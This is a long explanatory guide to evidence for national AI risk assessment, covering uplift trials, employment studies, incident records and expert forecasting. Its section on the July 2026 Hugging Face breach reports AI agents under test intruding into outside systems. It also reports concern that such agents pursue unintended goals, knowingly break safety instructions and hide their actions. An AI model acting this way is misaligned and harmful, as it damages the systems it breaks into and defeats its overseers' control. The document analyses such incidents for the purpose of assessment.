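*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift study on hands-on biology, which compared novices with and without AI help. The study ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training.

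The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76, the control group, had only the internet. If participants had chosen their own group, the most motivated might have picked AI, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of AI from the effect of motivation. Both groups had the internet, so the trial measured what AI adds to search engines and online videos. That is the right comparison for the improvement link in the chain of risk, because an amateur without AI could still use those sources.

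Before the trial began, the researchers announced the outcome they would measure, which was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Announcing it early stops researchers from trying many measures afterwards and reporting the most striking one. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

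This null result does not prove that AI makes no difference, though null results are often read that way. How close it comes to proof depends on statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but nearly everyone failed, which left only nine successes to compare. They calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Such a doubling would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12.3%. If AI had that effect, a trial like this would miss it nearly two times in three.

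The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Across all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The estimate still suggests that a very large benefit, such as a tenfold increase, is unlikely for these users and models.

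The trial does not justify the same reassurance about the models of late 2026. Participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and used GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Developers have since released several generations of models. Some of the older models' failures were also fixable. For example, they often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools for biologists make far fewer such errors.

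The trial also provides no direct evidence about skilled users. A novice may not notice that an answer is wrong or know what to ask next, while a trained biologist can discard the bad advice and use the rest. The same model could therefore help a biologist a great deal even if it hardly helps a student. A government worried about a hostile state's laboratory or a disaffected researcher needs a separate study with experienced participants.

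Other features of the trial could bias its results in either direction. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so members of the public would probably get less help. But participants could not study outside the sessions, which a determined attacker would do. They also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and nobody knows whether AI would help more or less with those steps.

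*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a very different result for work done on a computer. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible, because answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out by hand. The study gives the improvement as 4.16 times, but that is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

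Asking people whether AI helped them cannot replace a control group. In the laboratory trial, the AI group became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that AI was helping, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Either at least one group was misjudging AI, or AI's real value was too small for either group to see clearly.

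An assessor should also note who funded the trial. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though neither had authority over the trial's design. Because the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, a funder would have found it hard to influence that result unnoticed.

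A government that wants a firmer answer could run a larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%, it would need between 600 and 700 participants, more than four times as many. It would probably do better to count how many stages each person completes, since far more people get partway than finish. It should also repeat the trial regularly with current models. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, which is fast for a trial of this kind, but AI models can change substantially in that time.

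### Young workers in three countries

The evidence on jobs comes from statistics, because no government can assign AI to half of its country's employers at random. Studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI is reducing employment among young people.

In the United States, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. *Generative AI*, a study for the French central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a study for Canada's statistics agency, found that employment had generally grown whether or not a job was exposed. A later study by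 the same agency found little evidence that AI had caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | Aged 22–25, full-time | Aged 21–29 | Aged 15–29 |
| What researchers counted | Jobs held | New permanent contracts | Jobs held, and hiring |
| Main comparison | Less exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
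| Result | Jobs fell in exposed occupations and grew elsewhere | Hiring fell more in exposed occupations | Jobs grew and hiring fell, whatever the exposure |

The American figure, a 19% shortfall, is one of five percentages from the same study that a minister could quote accurately, each leaving a different impression. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The 19% shortfall comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81. Young people's employment across all the groups fell by about 2%, and employment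 at all ages grew by about 6%.

The 19% figure measures AI's effect only if exposed and less exposed jobs would have grown at the same rate without AI. They might not have, because exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, and the market for graduates may have weakened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs fell from 18 percentage points to 9.

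The smaller number may understate the effect. AI is good at the kind of knowledge taught in textbooks, so it may hurt graduates because of their education. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it should measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems right.

Remote work is a second rival explanation, since many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home. Employers may be less willing to take on beginners whom they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and called it premature to blame AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for remote work reduced their 18-point gap only to 15 points. They think the disagreement comes mainly from the data, because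 Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and identified junior workers by role instead of age. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports the same overlap in France, where the more a job suits remote work, the easier it is to automate.

The results also depend on which employers the data cover. ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 points in a national census survey, which was within the survey's margin of error.

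Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap, but two details make AI a more plausible cause. Jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and had fallen back to their earlier position by late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years after that. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, a pattern that higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce.

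Researchers can measure a job's exposure to AI by what AI could do or by what people actually use it for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried both, using records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for the second. Young people's employment fell in jobs where users mostly handed tasks over to Claude, but showed no such pattern where they mostly used Claude to assist them. The Canadian study separates exposed jobs that AI is likely to complement from those it is more likely to replace. A doctor, for example, might use AI every day without being easy to replace. Two countries could therefore classify the same occupation differently and get different results from identical labour markets. TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, warns that the lack of a standard definition complicates comparisons between countries.

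**Hires or jobs.** If a company with 100 employees loses ten and hires ten one year, then loses seven and hires seven the next, its hiring has dropped by 30% but it still employs 100 people. Something like this may be happening in France, where Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts are ending and that total employment at firms using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. The French press mostly reported the hiring figures. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* has a headline of 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people, and Journal du Net reports a 28% drop in junior hiring for office jobs. These figures matter to people looking for a first job, but they don't measure how many people AI has put out of work.

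Wide age bands can also hide an effect. Suppose AI had reduced the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by 19% and affected nobody else, and that this group makes up a third of workers aged 15 to 29. The reduction for the wider group would be only about 6%, which ordinary economic growth could easily offset. This may explain part of the difference between the American and Canadian findings. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Canadian firms have cut hiring in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, as Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* points out. Mehdi and Frenette list other possible influences on Canada's job market, including trade tensions with the United States and rapid population changes.

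Together, the studies suggest that young people have been getting fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI in at least two countries, and that AI is one plausible cause, but they aren't enough to estimate how many jobs a country has lost to AI. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, has similarly concluded that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

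Governments could learn more by linking firms' payroll records to surveys of which firms use AI. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been growing faster. A study should therefore compare firms that were growing at similar rates before some of them adopted it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Trials and statistics provide little evidence about rare events, which governments learn about mostly from incidents. The best-known incident so far is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The public account of the breach changed several times in two months.

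A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. A few days later Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose model it was. OpenAI then said that the agents were its own, that they included an unreleased model, and that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In late August OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also got into the systems of a Modal Labs customer and an account at another service.

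An assessor writing in mid-July could have named the victim but not the culprit. A week later, the assessor could have named both, but would not have known about the other victims or the missed warning. A report that relies on a recent incident should give the date of its information, and someone should check the passage about the incident again just before publication.

Scientific American reported that the intruder got some credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

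The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the incident, announcing it on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and it separates what the incident showed from what might happen later.

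On the first point, the panel concluded that three conditions had occurred together in a real system: the agents had a goal their developer did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed them to do so. Its immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. On the second, the panel examined how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it accept the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

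This separation is a good model for a national assessment, which could label three statements about the incident differently:

- "Agents under test at OpenAI broke into outside systems in July 2026." This is an established event.
- "Similar agents would do so again in similar conditions." This is an inference, and testers can check it by recreating the situation safely.
- "More capable agents will evade attempts to stop them." This is a forecast, and one incident is weak evidence for it.

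The panel's announcement is less careful than the structure of its brief. Its claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" goes further than a test in which the developer had turned safeguards down can support. The claim has to rest mainly on wider research on agents that pursue unintended goals, which the panel also used.

The incident fits two explanations. One is that OpenAI secured its test badly, which the missed alert in June supports. The other, which the panel considers the graver concern, is that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. *'Warning shots' for AI* treats the incident as support for long-standing warnings. Its publisher, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

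Both explanations may be partly right. Counting successful break-ins won't show how much each cause contributed, because better security would reduce the count under either explanation. But if training is part of the cause, agents will keep trying to get out of well-secured tests. Governments should therefore ask developers to report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### Where incident records come from

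Voluntary databases are the easiest source to use because anyone can search them. Their editors or software collect cases mostly from the news, so the databases are good for discovering kinds of harm the assessment team hadn't considered, but poor for measuring trends. They omit private harms, such as a loan that a bank's software wrongly refused, and most near misses. They probably also under-record incidents in countries whose languages the collectors don't read.

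A single incident can be counted in several ways. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face breach as one incident with 12 reports. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and OpenAI's later disclosure increased the number of known victims. An assessment that gives a total should state whether it counted incidents, reports, events or victims.

Readers also need to know who classified a case. The OECD runs a monitor that distinguishes incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it could have. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) classes the breach as an incident. But AI wrote the summary, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report the information as the official view of the OECD or its members, so it would be wrong to cite it as something "the OECD found".

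Mandatory reporting means that a law specifies who must report, what they must report and how soon. It should capture more cases than the news does, and in a consistent form. Its weak point is the definition of what must be reported. If companies must report only "serious harm", they will leave out near misses, and some will interpret "serious" as narrowly as they legally can.

Other industries have ways to collect reports of near misses. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential scheme that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields with useful practices, but warned that these may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor. A pilot usually notices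 a near collision, but an AI developer may not know that an agent misbehaved.

Company disclosures usually have the most technical detail, but the company decides what to include and when to publish. OpenAI identified itself after Hugging Face had made the attack public. According to 80,000 Hours, two other AI companies then disclosed their own incidents. These disclosures were useful, but they also mean that one well-publicised case can raise the number of known incidents even if agents behave no worse than before.

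### From a count to a rate

Suppose a government receives 50 reports of AI incidents one year and 100 the next. A newspaper could accurately write that incidents reported to the government had doubled. But suppose people also used AI four times as much, with 10 million tasks in the first year and 40 million in the second. The number of tasks is the denominator, the figure by which the assessor divides the count to get a rate:

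Year 1: 50 ÷ 10 million = 5 reports per million tasks

Year 2: 100 ÷ 40 million = 2.5 reports per million tasks

The reported rate has halved. It would be tempting to conclude that AI has become twice as safe per task, but that follows only if people reported the same share of incidents in both years. The true rate is

true rate = reports ÷ (tasks × share of incidents reported)

If people reported half of all incidents in the first year and a quarter in the second, there were 100 incidents and then 400, and the true rate was 10 per million tasks in both years. If the share reported instead rose from a quarter to a half, then with the same reports there were 200 incidents each year, and the true rate fell by three quarters, from 20 to 5 per million.

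An assessor can sometimes estimate how many incidents went unreported by comparing two lists. Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 20 appear in both. The second database contains a third of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the total is about 120. The two databases together list 80, so about 40 are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, which is doubtful when both depend on the news. Both will include famous cases and miss obscure ones, so the estimate will usually be too low.

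The denominator should match the risk. The number of tasks is a reasonable denominator for mistakes in everyday use, but the Hugging Face breach happened during a test with reduced safeguards, so the relevant denominator is the number of such tests. Dividing by the number of people who use ChatGPT would give a tiny and meaningless rate. For attacks by criminals, the number of organisations they could attack is more useful than the number of tasks, because most tasks have nothing to do with crime. A rise in the rate per task may also only mean that tasks have got longer, because an agent that works for a whole day has more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question.

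Total harm can also rise while the rate falls. In the example, the government received twice as many reports, and the police or hospitals may have dealt with twice as many victims. Officials need the count to plan emergency services and the rate to judge whether AI is getting safer. Neither measure helps much in assessing the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### What a country has to measure for itself

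A country can use some evidence from other countries. A model's score on a hacking test in London is also useful in Ottawa if the model and settings are the same. The results of the Massachusetts trial should apply fairly well to novices in other rich countries. But foreign tests reveal almost nothing about how many people in a country use AI, which of its systems are exposed, or how it copes when something fails.

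Assessors need to know how widely AI is used to work out how often it causes harm. The Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 firms in early 2026, and Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. The share was 64% among firms with 20 to 49 employees and 83% among those with at least 1,000. These figures include experimental use, so a firm where a few people are trying out a chatbot may count the same as one that relies on AI every day. The survey also leaves out smaller firms and the retail and wholesale trades, so it would be wrong to conclude that two-thirds of all French firms use AI. A government worried about fraud against small shops would need to survey them separately.

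Other gaps need different sources:

- **Harm before AI.** Officials need several years of figures on fraud, cyberattacks or wrongful benefit decisions from before AI was common. Without them, nobody can tell whether a high number is new.
- **Exposure.** Water companies, hospitals and banks know which of their systems an outsider can reach and how quickly they fix known flaws. A summary can go into the public report and the details can stay secret.
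- **Language.** Governments may have to test safeguards in Welsh or Inuktitut themselves, because developers have little commercial reason to check small languages thoroughly.
- **Work.** Employment law affects how companies respond to AI. Where dismissal is difficult, employers may stop hiring before they cut staff, so unemployment figures could miss the change for years.
- **Recovery.** Engineers and emergency planners can estimate how long a town would go without water and how many hospitals have their own supply.

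Much of this evidence is cheap to collect if a government starts early. The police could add a question about AI to the form for reporting fraud, with "don't know" as a possible answer, since many victims can't tell whether AI was used. A statistics agency could add two or three questions to an existing business survey. The wording should stay the same from year to year, because rewording a question can change the answers even when nothing else has changed.

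Opinion surveys don't fill these gaps. DG Trésor cites one in which 62% of French people thought that AI puts jobs at risk. That figure is useful to a minister who has to explain a policy, but it measures concern, which can rise because of news coverage while employment stays the same.

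## Collecting expert judgement where data are missing

A government may need to know how likely AI agents are to cut off a town's water by the end of 2028. There are no past cases to count, and a test on a simulated network covers only part of the question. Expert elicitation suits gaps like this. It is a structured method for collecting and combining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities.

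Elicitation wastes experts' time when someone could measure the answer, as the Banque de France did by surveying firms about their use of AI. Experts can also do worse than a simple calculation. In 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Even so, an assessor should calculate the trend first, show it to the experts and ask what could change it.

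Informal interviews are a common shortcut. Gladstone AI's report for the State Department, for example, included probabilities gathered informally. An official might talk to a dozen experts and write that "most consider a serious attack likely". But each expert may have imagined a different attack, and "likely" could mean 30% to one and 90% to another. If the official mentioned someone else's estimate, later answers probably moved towards it (anchoring). Readers can't tell who declined to talk or whose answers the official left out. Interviews are more useful before officials collect estimates, for discovering scenarios and working out what to ask.

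### Running an elicitation

The organiser begins by defining an event, a date and a way to decide whether the event happened. "Will AI cause a serious attack on the water supply?" has none of these. A better question would be "By 31 December 2028, will the NCSC report a cyberattack, carried out mainly by AI agents, that cut off water to at least 10,000 British homes for more than 24 hours?"

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was hard to define, and the organisers settled on a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

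LEAP's organisers also asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030, then mistakenly reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panelist who is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid" does not necessarily think that rapid progress has a 30% chance. The organisers corrected the report after readers objected, as the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show.

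The organiser then chooses a group that covers every step leading to the possible harm and includes people known to disagree. A small group can be enough to show where opinions differ. METR, a research group that tests AI models, ran a pilot with eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters and asked what they would expect if certain hypothetical events occurred (METR, 2025). Eighteen people cannot represent a whole field, but their answers can show which future test results would change their minds.

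Before seeing anyone else's estimate, each expert privately writes down their own, with the best reasons for a higher and a lower figure. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance. For unprecedented events, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and writing down the assumptions and evidence behind each choice.

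Next, the organiser circulates the estimates and reasons without names, so that participants judge a junior engineer's argument on the same terms as a prizewinner's. The reasons are often more informative than the numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Some took it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that government restrictions could follow soon, while others thought voluntary restraint would substitute for government action.

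The experts then revise their estimates, again in private. The organiser should keep both the original and revised estimates, because experts may move closer together for good or bad reasons. If five people change their figures after a network engineer explains how water companies isolate their pumps, they have probably learned something. But if they all move towards the middle without giving a new reason, they may just be uncomfortable standing out.

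Finally, the organiser combines the estimates and publishes them all, without names if necessary, along with the number of people who declined or dropped out.

### One answer from five estimates

Suppose five experts put the chance of the water attack at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine their estimates.

The mean is (1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 40) ÷ 5 = 11.6%.

The median, or middle estimate, is 5%.

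The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*, so 40% becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.667. The organiser multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability:

(0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 0.6667)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0604

0.0604 ÷ (1 + 0.0604) ≈ 5.7%

Two reports based on the same five experts could therefore give different estimates of a risk, about 12% in one and 5% in the other, depending on the method used to combine their answers. A ministry that acts on every risk above 10% would act on the first estimate but not the second. The report must name the method, and the organiser should choose it before seeing the answers.

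Extreme views affect the methods differently. If the most worried expert says 80% instead of 40%, the mean rises to 19.6%, the geometric mean of odds rises to about 8%, and the median stays at 5%. If the least worried expert says 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 2.3%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four experts thought.

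Taking the mean of the experts' estimates makes sense if the assessor believes that one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. The median better describes a typical expert's view. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the median did better than the mean on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions. The median's error score was 0.1110 against the mean's 0.1123 for superforecasters, and 0.1450 against 0.1586 for the public. The difference was tiny for superforecasters and larger for the public, who sometimes give wild answers. These results come from questions whose answers are now known, so they are weak evidence about how to combine estimates of an unprecedented disaster.

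Sometimes the choice makes no difference to the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would halve the chance of an attack that would cost £5 billion. It pays for itself if the chance of the attack is above 0.4%. All five experts put the chance higher than that, so the safeguard is worth buying on any of their estimates, even though the estimates differ by a factor of 40.

### Surveys, Delphi rounds and forecasting panels

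| Method | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Many experts answer once | Shows the range of opinion in a field | Experts can't discuss or reconsider, and wording affects the answers |
| Delphi rounds | Experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again | Clears up misunderstandings | Takes months, and people drop out |
| Forecasting panel | The same people answer dated questions over several years | Shows who changes their mind and who was right | The record covers mostly short-term questions |
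| Weighting by past accuracy | The organiser gives more weight to people who did well on earlier questions | Rewards skill instead of reputation | Earlier questions may not resemble the new one |

The wording of a question can shift expert forecasts by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. A machine that did every task better could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how respondents reacted to the two questions.

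The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the result of a similar survey one year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers it an open question whether such shifts reflect real progress or an old habit of expecting AGI in 15 to 25 years. A panel that surveys the same people repeatedly can help answer this, because the organiser can see who changed their minds and ask them why, whereas two one-off surveys may have reached different people.

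There is little basis in this field for weighting experts' judgements by accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was small enough to be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on existential risk. Giving the best short-term forecasters more weight would therefore not settle who is right about a catastrophe. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made a much larger difference, improving accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual.

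### The 2026 Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their 272 participants came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The panel therefore consisted of specialists in AI risk, only some of whom were AI scientists.

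For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

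| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. The intervals around the averages show how precisely the researchers know the panel's average, so they are much narrower than the range of individual opinions.

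These figures depend heavily on the definition of "catastrophic", which covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts' 21% figure for AI weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not an estimate of the chance that they kill a million people, because some experts may have been thinking only of financial loss.

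The thresholds are also far from equivalent. A million deaths equal $100 billion only if each death is valued at $100,000, much less than rich countries use when deciding what to spend on road safety. The financial threshold is also not very high. Cyberattacks cost British organisations £14.7 billion a year, or more than £70 billion over five years, which is not far short of $100 billion. An expert who added up losses worldwide could reach "catastrophic" without imagining any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have pictured different routes to the threshold and that small changes to it could move a risk above or below 10%. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, and this change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion with no category.

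Stricter definitions tend to produce lower estimates. Earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set its threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The participants also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Of all 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds, a good rate for such a long questionnaire, but between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend hours answering questions about it. For example, if the 20% who answered put a risk at 20% on average, and the other 80% would have put it at 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 8%. Nobody knows how the others would have answered,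 but a response rate this low leaves room for a large error.

The percentages for different risks should not be combined either. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but if all 18 described the same disaster, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and some of their categories overlap. For example, an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

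For a national assessment, the study is most useful as a list of risks to examine and reasons to test. Its exact ranking matters less, because the severity scores of the top four risks all fall between 3.47 and 3.49 out of 5. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, and participants may have imagined different measures, so the fall from 21% to 12% does not estimate what any policy would achieve. A government would also have to set thresholds for harm within its own borders.

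### Who has predicted AI progress well

AI specialists have generally predicted AI progress better than superforecasters, but both groups have underestimated its speed. The 2022 tournament included questions about four AI achievements that had happened by July 2025. Specialists had given them an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

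The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions they shared, including those on climate technology and nuclear weapons. The specialists' advantage on AI rests on only four results. The same advances in language models contributed to all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

Superforecasters have since revised their forecasts more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Both groups were still cautious about the near future, expecting that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. METR had already measured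 a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

In October, LEAP panelist Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel but still forecast a score of only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. The worst miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026.

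Some specialists have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later revised that estimate to 75%.

A risk assessment needs predictions of harm, but people who predict AI benchmark scores well won't necessarily predict how people will use AI or what harm will result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts from 421 volunteers, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. But they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They also expected three leading AI companies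 to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, about half the actual figure, and overestimated public concern. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

The two groups' records are even less helpful for catastrophes. Domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and no one has a record of predicting events that have never happened. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that predictions on about a million forecasting questions generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of expert on AGI and finds none especially reliable. A government should therefore include both specialists and skilled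 generalists and publish their estimates separately. If the two groups disagree by a factor of ten, that disagreement is the most useful finding, and a blended number would hide it.

Governments can now add AI forecasters to an expert panel at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes results consistent with the two groups being equally accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers still don't know whether this success extends to less conventional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Risk assessments contain many such questions. An AI estimate could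 be a useful check on the panel, but assessors should label it as AI-generated and name the model, since its developer may have a stake in the answer.

### What Bengio and LeCun disagree about

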